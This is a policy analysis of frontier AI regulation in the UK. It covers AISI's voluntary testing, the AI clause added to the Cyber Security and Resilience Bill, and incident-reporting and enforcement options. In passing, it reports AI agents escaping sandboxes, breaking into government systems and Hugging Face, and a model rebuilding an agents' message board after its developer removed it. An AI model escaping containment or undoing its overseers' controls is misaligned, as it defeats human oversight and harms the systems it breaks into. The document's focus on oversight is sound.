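The UK cannot require a frontier AI developer to publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report or submit a model for testing. Parliament has passed no law on frontier AI, and the government appears not to have published a draft. Developers must still obey general British laws. Ministers want to add powers over AI to a cyber security bill, but for now officials rely mostly on voluntary agreements to learn about a model before its release.

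### The bill that never appeared

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's plans, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those companies. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had planned a short bill requiring companies to give their models to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, for testing. They postponed it, partly to align with the Trump administration. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, started planning a broader bill for the next parliamentary session that would also cover copyright. This probably made further delay more likely, because ministers would have to settle a bitter dispute between AI companies and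 the creative industries before they could regulate the risks of new models.

The next session began in May 2026. Neither Keir Starmer nor Andy Burnham, who succeeded him as prime minister that year, has introduced the bill.

Burnham has put more emphasis on an international agreement. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told Labour's conference that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to put AI "centre stage", and that a global code would follow. At the same conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

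Narayan argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this was an overstatement. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime and can avoid the problem by buying licences.

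Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator, but dropped that claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. A company can train a model in California and sell it in London, so a British restriction on training would not protect British users from that model.

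### What AISI gets by agreement

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said these specialists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to identify risks early and check safeguards. This work gives the government evidence it could not get from published documents. For example, AISI found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

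The developer decides whether AISI sees a model, and on what terms. AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, explain an incident or delay a release. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of legal powers to obtain access as one of ten gaps in British policy.

Even if a developer is willing to provide a model, its government may not allow it. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models. AISI resumed testing only after British ministers had negotiated with both the companies and the US government. A British law could not fully remove this risk, because if the UK ordered a company to provide a model and the US ordered the company to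 withhold it, the company would have to disobey one of them.

The table compares what the UK can obtain now with what it can compel.

| What the government might want | How it can get it now | Can it compel the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework or transparency report | Read what the developer publishes voluntarily or under foreign laws | No |
| Access to a model before release | AISI's agreements with developers | No |
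| Report of an AI agent escaping its controls | The developer's goodwill | No, unless another law applies |
| Report of a personal data breach | UK data protection law | Yes, normally within 72 hours |
| Delay to a dangerous release | Persuasion | No dedicated power |

Data protection law could have applied to some of the incidents of 2026 if they had exposed British people's personal data. But it was written to protect privacy, so it would not require a company to report that its agents had escaped a sandbox if they hadn't touched personal data.

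### The measures of 12 October

By October, AI agents had broken into government systems in several countries, and ministers were under pressure to respond. Narayan told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. Most of the measures he announced would improve the government's defences.

The largest was an expansion of a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments. Narayan said in a speech the same day that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

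The government also began planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. AISI is working on this with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that a major incident involving agents could develop faster and spread further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. A response plan would help officials contain such an incident, but someone would still have to tell them it had started.

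Narayan promised to explore how Britain's expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify developers' claims about their models. Lord Vallance chairs a taskforce that oversees the government's wider work on AI and reports to the prime minister.

Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but he had no legal power to enforce this. The only measure that could lead to new duties for companies was a plan to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including by finding ways to identify and report near misses.

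### A cyber bill becomes an AI bill

The bill updates the rules that protect the computer systems behind essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, and the government did not design it to regulate AI developers.

In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the legislation's definition of a digital service. According to UK Parliament's list of amendments, they wanted to know whether the definition already included language models and AI agents.

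On 19 October the government proposed an AI clause of its own. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. A related change would allow information to be shared abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States.

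Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, described it as much more powerful. In the UnHerd opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them test their own models, and that companies that refused could face sanctions. The two descriptions are compatible, because a government may need to inspect a company's systems to find out why an incident happened. But a power to make developers test their models could go well beyond investigating past incidents. It could give the UK an authority that no American state has, depending on how ministers used it.

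The government plans to consult industry and then set the details through secondary legislation, the rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. Parliament can normally accept or reject these rules but not amend them. Until ministers make them, developers cannot know exactly what they will have to do, and the public gets no new information from the clause.

### Whom the bill could reach

The bill could also cover AI developers by letting regulators designate "critical suppliers", which the UK government describes as the most important suppliers to essential and digital services. These companies would have to meet cyber security requirements. Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could become a critical supplier.

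That is possible, but regulators decide whom to designate, and a sale would not automatically lead to designation. An electricity network that relied on a model to balance supply and demand would give its regulator a strong reason to designate the developer, while an office that used the same model to draft emails would not. The hardest cases would involve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer may not know that an essential service is using its model and may have no contract with that service.

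The bill's general incident rules are much broader than California's SB 53. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, an organisation would have to report any incident "capable of having an adverse effect" on the security of its systems. It would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72 hours, and the NCSC would receive the same information. This wording covers near misses, without any need to show that the event made a catastrophe more likely.

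But the general rules apply only to organisations that the bill regulates, not to every AI developer. Suppose an AI agent broke into a hospital's records system and staff noticed at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The hospital would have to send its first notice by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full one by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The agent's developer would have no deadline under these rules unless a regulator had designated it, even though it would know far more than the hospital about why the agent acted as it did. If the agent had instead broken into a company outside the regulated sectors, as happened to Hugging Face, the general rules might not require anyone to report it.

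The AI clause could close this gap if ministers used it to make developers report such incidents themselves. Carla Baker of the cyber security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster a week before the clause appeared that compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the rules defined an incident. She added that reporting would achieve little unless companies also monitored their agents. Ministers will have to answer the same questions about scope and definitions when they write the secondary legislation.

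Even a generous reading of the clause would leave out some risks. The government has described it as a response to AI cyber security incidents, including those in which a system escapes human control. A model that helped someone design a biological weapon would be at least as dangerous, but a cyber security law is poorly suited to that risk.

### Objections to how the clause was introduced

Smith's strongest complaint is about scrutiny. MPs had debated the bill for months before the clause existed. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the official record of the bill's progress, shows that it finished its main stages in the House of Commons on 16 June. The Lords committee that examines powers given to ministers reported on 21 July, and the Lords held detailed committee debates in early September.

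The government then proposed the clause at the last stage at which the Lords normally make substantial changes. Smith expected a debate on Monday 26 October, one week after the clause appeared, to be the only real chance to examine it. Because the bill began in the Commons, MPs also have to agree to the change before it can become law, but debates on Lords amendments are usually short.

Smith is less persuasive in calling the move quiet, since Narayan had told Parliament on 12 October that he was considering such changes. The clause's coverage of foreign companies is also less unusual than the article implies. California's law covers developers based outside the state, and a British law that excluded foreign companies would miss almost every frontier developer.

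The objection to the clause's breadth is stronger. Ministers have good reason to keep some flexibility, because AI incidents are changing quickly and a definition written in 2026 may soon be out of date. But a wide power gives developers little certainty, and a later government could use it far more aggressively, or not at all. Parliament could have limited that risk by writing the main duties into the Act and leaving only technical details to ministers.

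### Would a British law cost access to new models?

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law on frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that Reynolds told the BBC no single country could pass such a law. He warned that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated. He also opposed making pre-release testing a legal requirement. Days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for such testing to become the norm.

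Taken literally, the first claim is wrong, because three American states have passed frontier AI laws. Reynolds's point makes more sense as a claim about bargaining power. Most leading developers are American, and a company might give up British customers more readily than Californian or European ones. He warned that having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. But Britain does have a company to regulate in Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models and has its headquarters in London, although its owner is American.

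Smith cites GovAI research that offers some evidence on access. Developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, relative to their US releases. The EU figure supports Reynolds's concern, but the four-point gap between the EU and the UK may have causes other than the EU's AI Act, including its privacy and competition laws. The UK had delays without a frontier AI law, so avoiding one does not guarantee access.

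Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a regulator, according to The Guardian's reporting cited by Constantin. That is plausible, because a developer may speak more freely to a partner than to a body that can fine it. But the present arrangement is fragile too, since the Trump administration's block cut off foreign testers when Britain had no such regulator.

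Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It clearly has the legal power to do so, but it is harder to know what developers would accept before delaying a release or leaving. Reynolds's argument is most convincing against compulsory testing, which could hold up a launch while officials finished the tests. A company that already publishes its safety framework in California would have much less reason to withhold a model because Britain asked for the same document.

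## How could a UK draft law put transparency first?

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, is the closest thing Britain has to a brief for a frontier AI bill. The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and made recommendations on each. It praised AISI but warned that, under voluntary agreements, companies don't have to show AISI unreleased models or tell it about incidents, and nobody has to act when officials and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

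The table lists the ten gaps the committee identified and what a law limited to disclosure could do about each. The right-hand column is an inference from how such laws have worked elsewhere, not the committee's view.

| Gap | What disclosure alone could do |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Reveal each company's thresholds, without setting a national one |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | Nothing |
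| No independent verification of safety claims | Give a future verifier written claims to check |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Reveal internal use, without controlling it |
| No safety evidence before release | Close much of the gap, if the evidence is due before release |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Close the gap |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Nothing |
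| Weak safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights | Give warning of the release |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Give victims evidence |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Nothing, unless the same law protects them |

The committee thinks Britain needs more than one approach and suggests it may need five: targeted laws against known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It also says that a government accountable to Parliament must decide how much risk society should accept. Under SB 53, by contrast, each company chooses its own thresholds.

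Ministers have accepted part of this argument. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of an exchange on 30 November in which the prime minister set out four principles. He said humans must keep control of AI at every level, and developers must be "transparent about what they know and report incidents rapidly". Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage risks. Developers should also aim to put their models in the hands of good actors.

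Burnham also quoted a letter in which AISI said it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. But he offered the principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain's G20 presidency, and six days later Reynolds rejected a frontier AI law. The government therefore supports transparency and independent checks in principle but refuses to legislate for them.

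### A narrow bill or a broad one?

The case for a narrow first bill dates from September 2024, when ministers were reportedly planning to make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, academia and civil society, argued that such a bill should aim to build the government's capacity and its understanding of the risks. Under its proposal, only well-resourced developers would have to manage risks and report on them. The paper also recommended publishing a timetable for other AI legislation alongside the bill, and warned that calling it an "AI bill" would greatly overstate its scope.

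The paper argued that restrictive rules were not yet justified because frontier models posed limited cyber and biological risks. That view of the risks is now out of date, as AI agents have since broken into companies and government systems. These break-ins strengthen the case for the reporting duties in a narrow bill, but they also make it harder to justify stopping there.

Others want Parliament to start with a much broader law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee objects that large developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. Its chair, Alex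 Sobel, called for a single AI regulator with the "teeth to ensure enforcement", according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). In a Lords debate that Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, as describing the government's approach as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

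These critics are right that a frontier transparency law would do nothing for a worker wrongly accused by software. But a single bill covering everything would have to settle employment, policing, copyright and liability before anyone had to report an escaped AI agent, and the last attempt to combine frontier safety with copyright produced no bill. A narrow bill with a published timetable for the other issues is the better choice, provided ministers keep to the timetable.

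### Who should the law cover?

Copying California's test (10^26 FLOP of training compute and $500 million in revenue) would be simplest for developers, but it would miss a well-funded start-up with no sales. Drafters could fix this by covering any company above the compute threshold that exceeds either the revenue limit or a limit on computing costs. The law could also let ministers designate a smaller but dangerous model, as the AI Office can, provided they publish their reasons.

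No test of this kind will cover everything important. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang also note that half of the agent tools people had downloaded by early 2026 could operate in unconstrained environments. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot monitor every copy, so it could not report what most copies do.

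Open-weight developers need both a duty and an incentive to take part. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a meeting of experts in Oxford, suggests offering these developers free evaluations and safety certification. That could appeal to a company that wants business customers, but a developer that doesn't care about its reputation could ignore the offer.

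### What should be public, and who should receive the rest?

Companies should publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports so that outsiders can compare a company's promises with its conduct. They should give details of internal use, security flaws and live incidents to officials in confidence. Redaction is the hard part, because readers cannot judge a company's reasons for it. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted, perhaps for good reasons, much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A British law could give officials the full version of every published document, as the EU's code of practice largely does, and let them order a company to restore material it had no good reason to remove.

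The reports need to go to a body with legal powers, which AISI does not have. The Tony Blair Institute argues that making AISI a regulator would undermine its position as a trusted technical body. It prefers a model like the National Data Guardian, a statutory adviser on health data that produces guidance while the Information Commissioner enforces the law. It also warns that ministers promised to make another advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, independent but never did.

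The National Cyber Security Centre is an obvious body to receive reports of cyber incidents, but it has no particular expertise in biological weapons. Splitting reports among existing regulators would also be a mistake. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, found that the technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, and that the reports some regulators collect would probably miss new kinds of harm from frontier AI.

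The most workable arrangement is a small frontier AI office inside an existing regulator, with AISI as its technical adviser. The office would receive reports, demand further information and impose penalties. AISI would analyse the evidence and keep its voluntary relationships with developers. Developers might still speak less freely to AISI if they knew it advised the office, so the law should specify when AISI may pass on what it learns.

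The office would also need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because few people understand frontier AI and many of them work for the companies. In September, the chair of the science committee asked ministers how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a senior role at Anthropic (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### Should near misses count?

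GovAI's recommendation to cover near misses has a British precedent in the cyber security bill, which defines an incident broadly. To keep the number of reports about AI agents manageable, the reporting duty could apply only when an agent got past a control that should have contained it, whether or not anyone was hurt. The office could ask developers to report less serious failures as quarterly totals.

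This wording would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring anyone to calculate whether it had made a catastrophe more likely. It would not cover a model that gave dangerous biological advice while staying inside its sandbox, so the law would need a second category for serious misuse.

### What belongs in the Act?

Technical details go out of date quickly, so the Tony Blair Institute would leave thresholds, model access, evaluation metrics and reporting formats mostly to secondary legislation. It also advises against writing the voluntary commitments directly into an Act, because not all of them would translate easily into legal requirements.

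Leaving the main duties to ministers would repeat the weakness of the October clause in the cyber security bill. The Act itself should therefore contain the duties, the categories of incident, the maximum penalties, the limits on confidentiality and the protection for whistleblowers. Ministers could then adjust the compute threshold, the reporting form and the detailed list of reportable events, with Parliament's approval. California delegated too little, so only its legislature can change the definitions of who is covered.

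### Can Britain enforce the law against foreign companies?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that the firms developing the most advanced models are mostly American and Chinese, and outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British court can't easily seize a company's assets if they are all abroad. But most leading American developers have British customers, and many have staff in London.

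Drafters can use that presence. The law could apply to anyone who offers a frontier model in Britain and require foreign developers to appoint a legal representative there. Penalties could rise with worldwide revenue, as under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines on internet companies of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Government departments could also refuse to buy models from developers that will not report incidents, and ministers could probably arrange this without a new Act.

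A law that applied only to companies with UK sales would not cover a foreign laboratory that sold nothing there but whose agent attacked a British hospital. Caputo and colleagues propose covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. They present this as a backstop for emergencies, and suggest that Britain otherwise rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators. That division is sensible because it gives officials a legal basis to demand answers after an attack without claiming to supervise every laboratory in the world. However, a demand might achieve little against a hostile or distant company.

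### Should filings for California or the EU be enough?

Developers could usually comply with a British Act by reusing documents they had published under other jurisdictions' rules. A company could send the British office its Californian safety framework with a short supplement on anything the Act added. The EU's Model Report contains much more than a Californian transparency report, so a developer that had written one for the EU would already have most of what British officials might want.

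Incident reports need more care, because accepting a foreign filing could mean accepting a foreign definition of a reportable incident. California's officials decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below their threshold, so Britain would have received no report under a rule that treated compliance with SB 53 as sufficient. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes, but Britain has no automatic right to see what the AI Office receives. The British Act should set its own reporting threshold but let developers report on another jurisdiction's form.

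If a developer discovered a serious cyber breach at noon on a Monday in 2027, a 72-hour British deadline would fall at noon on Thursday, the same as New York's. The EU Code's five-day deadline would fall on Saturday, and California's on the Tuesday of the third week. If the incident qualified everywhere, one report ready by Thursday noon could meet all four deadlines. Hoefer argues that governments will deal with AI harms more easily if everyone works from a shared factual record, and a common form would help to create one. It would also spare engineers from describing the same incident in several different ways while still responding to it.

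### An illustrative first bill

The following bill is an illustration, not a proposal by the government, the committee or a think tank. It lists duties in the order in which they would give Britain information it cannot already get.

| Priority | Duty | Purpose | Main cost | Other powers it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report serious incidents and near misses within 72 hours, including those in testing and internal use | Warn officials in time to respond | Monitoring, logs and staff time during an emergency | An office to receive reports, with power to demand logs and further details |
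| 2 | Let staff and outside evaluators warn the office without punishment | Provide evidence the company does not control | Legal disputes and some risk to trade secrets | Technical staff to assess warnings, and remedies for retaliation |
| 3 | Send the office a confidential summary of internal use every quarter | Show officials the risks of unreleased models | Specialists' time and a risk of leaks | Secure storage and power to set the questions |
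| 4 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Put promises on record for outsiders to check | Small for companies that already comply with SB 53 | Fines and, later, audits |
| 5 | Publish a transparency report by the day of release and give the office the full version | Let customers and researchers examine the evidence | Small to moderate | Power to review redactions and, later, access to the model |

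California centred its law on published documents. Britain has less reason to do so, because anyone in London can already read the frameworks that companies publish for California. A British duty to publish would add little new information at first, though it would let a British authority enforce the companies' commitments and would protect the public if California repealed its law or Congress overrode it. Requiring incident reports and accounts of how companies use their models internally would provide new information, because companies now send these to foreign officials or to nobody.

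Whistleblower protection comes second because it needs few resources and British law already provides some of it. The Employment Rights Act protects workers who reasonably believe that they are disclosing, in the public interest, a danger to any individual's health or safety, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. The bill would need to add the new office to the official bodies that workers can approach and extend protection to outside evaluators, whom SB 53 leaves out. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) advises covering all possible risks instead of listing particular routes to catastrophe, as SB 53 does. The bill would help a British employee in a Californian company's London office but could do little for a colleague in San Francisco.

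The fifth duty involves a trade-off over timing. If the full report arrived ten working days before release, AISI could read it and raise concerns, which would address the committee's complaint about missing safety evidence. But a company that finished its tests the night before a launch would have to delay it. Ministers could start by requiring delivery on the day of release, then require it earlier once they knew how long AISI needed for a useful review.

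The government could test the reporting form before Parliament passed a law. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommends that the government begin by reporting incidents in its own use of AI in public services. Officials would discover which questions were unclear before companies faced penalties for answering them badly.

### Three ways to sequence the powers

One way to compare three possible regimes is to apply each to the Hugging Face breach. Suppose each had been in force in Britain in May 2026, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity, and had covered OpenAI's internal tests.

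A law requiring only transparency might have given British officials a report before the agents reached Hugging Face, but they would have had to take OpenAI's word that it had fixed the problem. Such a law needs the fewest staff and is the easiest to pass. The political danger is that ministers could pass it and then take no further action.

Under **transparency with access and verification**, officials could also have demanded logs, examined the models and sent an independent expert to check the repair. The expert might have noticed that a model had rebuilt the agents' message board after OpenAI removed it. This regime matches Burnham's principles and would address the committee's gaps on model access and independent verification.

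Verification would take longer to set up because Britain has few qualified auditors and the US government could still stop a company from sharing a model. The Tony Blair Institute suggests that the government could promise in advance to buy assurance services, which would give firms a reason to train staff. It also sees a strong case for making industry help pay for safety testing. The committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, which is plausible now that Illinois has created a market for audits.

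**A full regime with power to halt a model** is the only option that could stop a dangerous release in Britain against a developer's wishes. It would have helped little in July, when OpenAI was testing its models internally, because a British order to stop selling a product would not have ended a test on an American company's systems. The power would matter more if a model on sale in Britain was helping people attack hospitals. The regime would need a definition of unacceptable risk, reliable tests, and quick access to a court. It would also give developers their strongest reason to release models elsewhere first.

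An emergency power is easier to justify than a licensing system. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience calls for strong legal powers to direct AI companies during an acute incident, according to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Such a power could be limited to imminent and serious harm and expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. Companies would not need permission for ordinary releases.

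Transparency with access and verification is the best first Act of the three. Disclosure alone would leave Britain relying on companies' own accounts, and the committee is right that this is the weakness of the present system. Leaving verification to a second bill might delay it for a long time, since Labour has already failed for more than two years to introduce even a narrow first one. Parliament could pass both sets of powers together, with reporting requirements taking effect first and audits and inspections starting a year or two later.

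The Act should fix those dates itself. Ministers do not always bring into force what Parliament has passed, as with the age checks for pornography websites in the Digital Economy Act 2017. An emergency power to halt a model could go into the same Act if ministers agreed on a tight definition, but it should not delay the rest.

### Would early drafting avoid SB 1047's course?

An attractive argument for starting with disclosure is that it might help a British bill avoid the fate of SB 1047, which added its publication duty only days before the final vote and never became law.

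In the United States, a bill's survival depended more on what it demanded of developers than on when legislators added disclosure requirements. SB 1047 required incident reports from its first version, and California Governor Newsom's veto message did not object to them or to publication requirements. Opponents mainly attacked the bill's compute threshold, liability provisions and shutdown duty. California's SB 53 gained its transparency duties by amendment in July 2025 and became law. New York's bill included transparency duties before SB 53 did, but industry still persuaded the governor to weaken the act.

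Britain also has no governor who can veto a bill, and a government with a majority can usually pass what it introduces. The greater risk is that it introduces nothing. The 2024 plan was far narrower than SB 1047 and never reached Parliament. Breese reported in October 2026 that ministers were still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A short disclosure bill would give them less to disagree about, but they would still have to want to legislate.

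A more modest advantage of early drafting is better scrutiny. In October, MPs on the business committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee said it would use this evidence to assess the cyber security bill's new protections, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). By then the bill had finished its main stages in the Commons. If a draft had been published earlier, the same witnesses could have told MPs which near misses a definition would cover while there was still plenty of time to change it.

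### Would developers withhold their models?

Reynolds's warning about access to new models is a weaker objection to paperwork than to compulsory tests, which can delay a launch. Suppose a hypothetical developer earns £400 million a year in Britain and spends £4 million, or 1 percent of that, on staff and lawyers to meet the British duties. If officials instead held up for three months a model that brought in half of its British revenue, £50 million of sales would be at risk. The developer would have little reason to leave over the paperwork, but it might well launch elsewhere first to avoid the wait.

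Australia, another mid-sized market, has also proposed national rules, which could require reports of "rogue AI" incidents, according to cmwlsn (2026) in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*. A developer that avoided every country with such a duty would give up more customers each time another adopted one. Caputo and colleagues hope for a "London Effect", in which a well-designed British law influences companies and governments abroad. Similarly, oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that enforcing companies' existing commitments would give Britain more international influence. Both are more optimistic than the evidence allows, since Britain would be following California and the EU on most of these duties, though it could still set an example on near misses.

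Burnham told MPs that he had spoken directly to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. This makes a mass withdrawal less likely, though people who support guardrails in general may not accept a particular British duty. The near-miss rule is the least certain part because it would require more than California does, and a company might worry that a report to the British authorities would be used in an American lawsuit.

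Ministers could reduce that worry by keeping the reports confidential, aligning the form with the EU's and limiting the reports' use as evidence in British courts, though they could not bind a court in California. During a consultation, they could also ask developers which duties would change their release plans and request the figures behind their answers.
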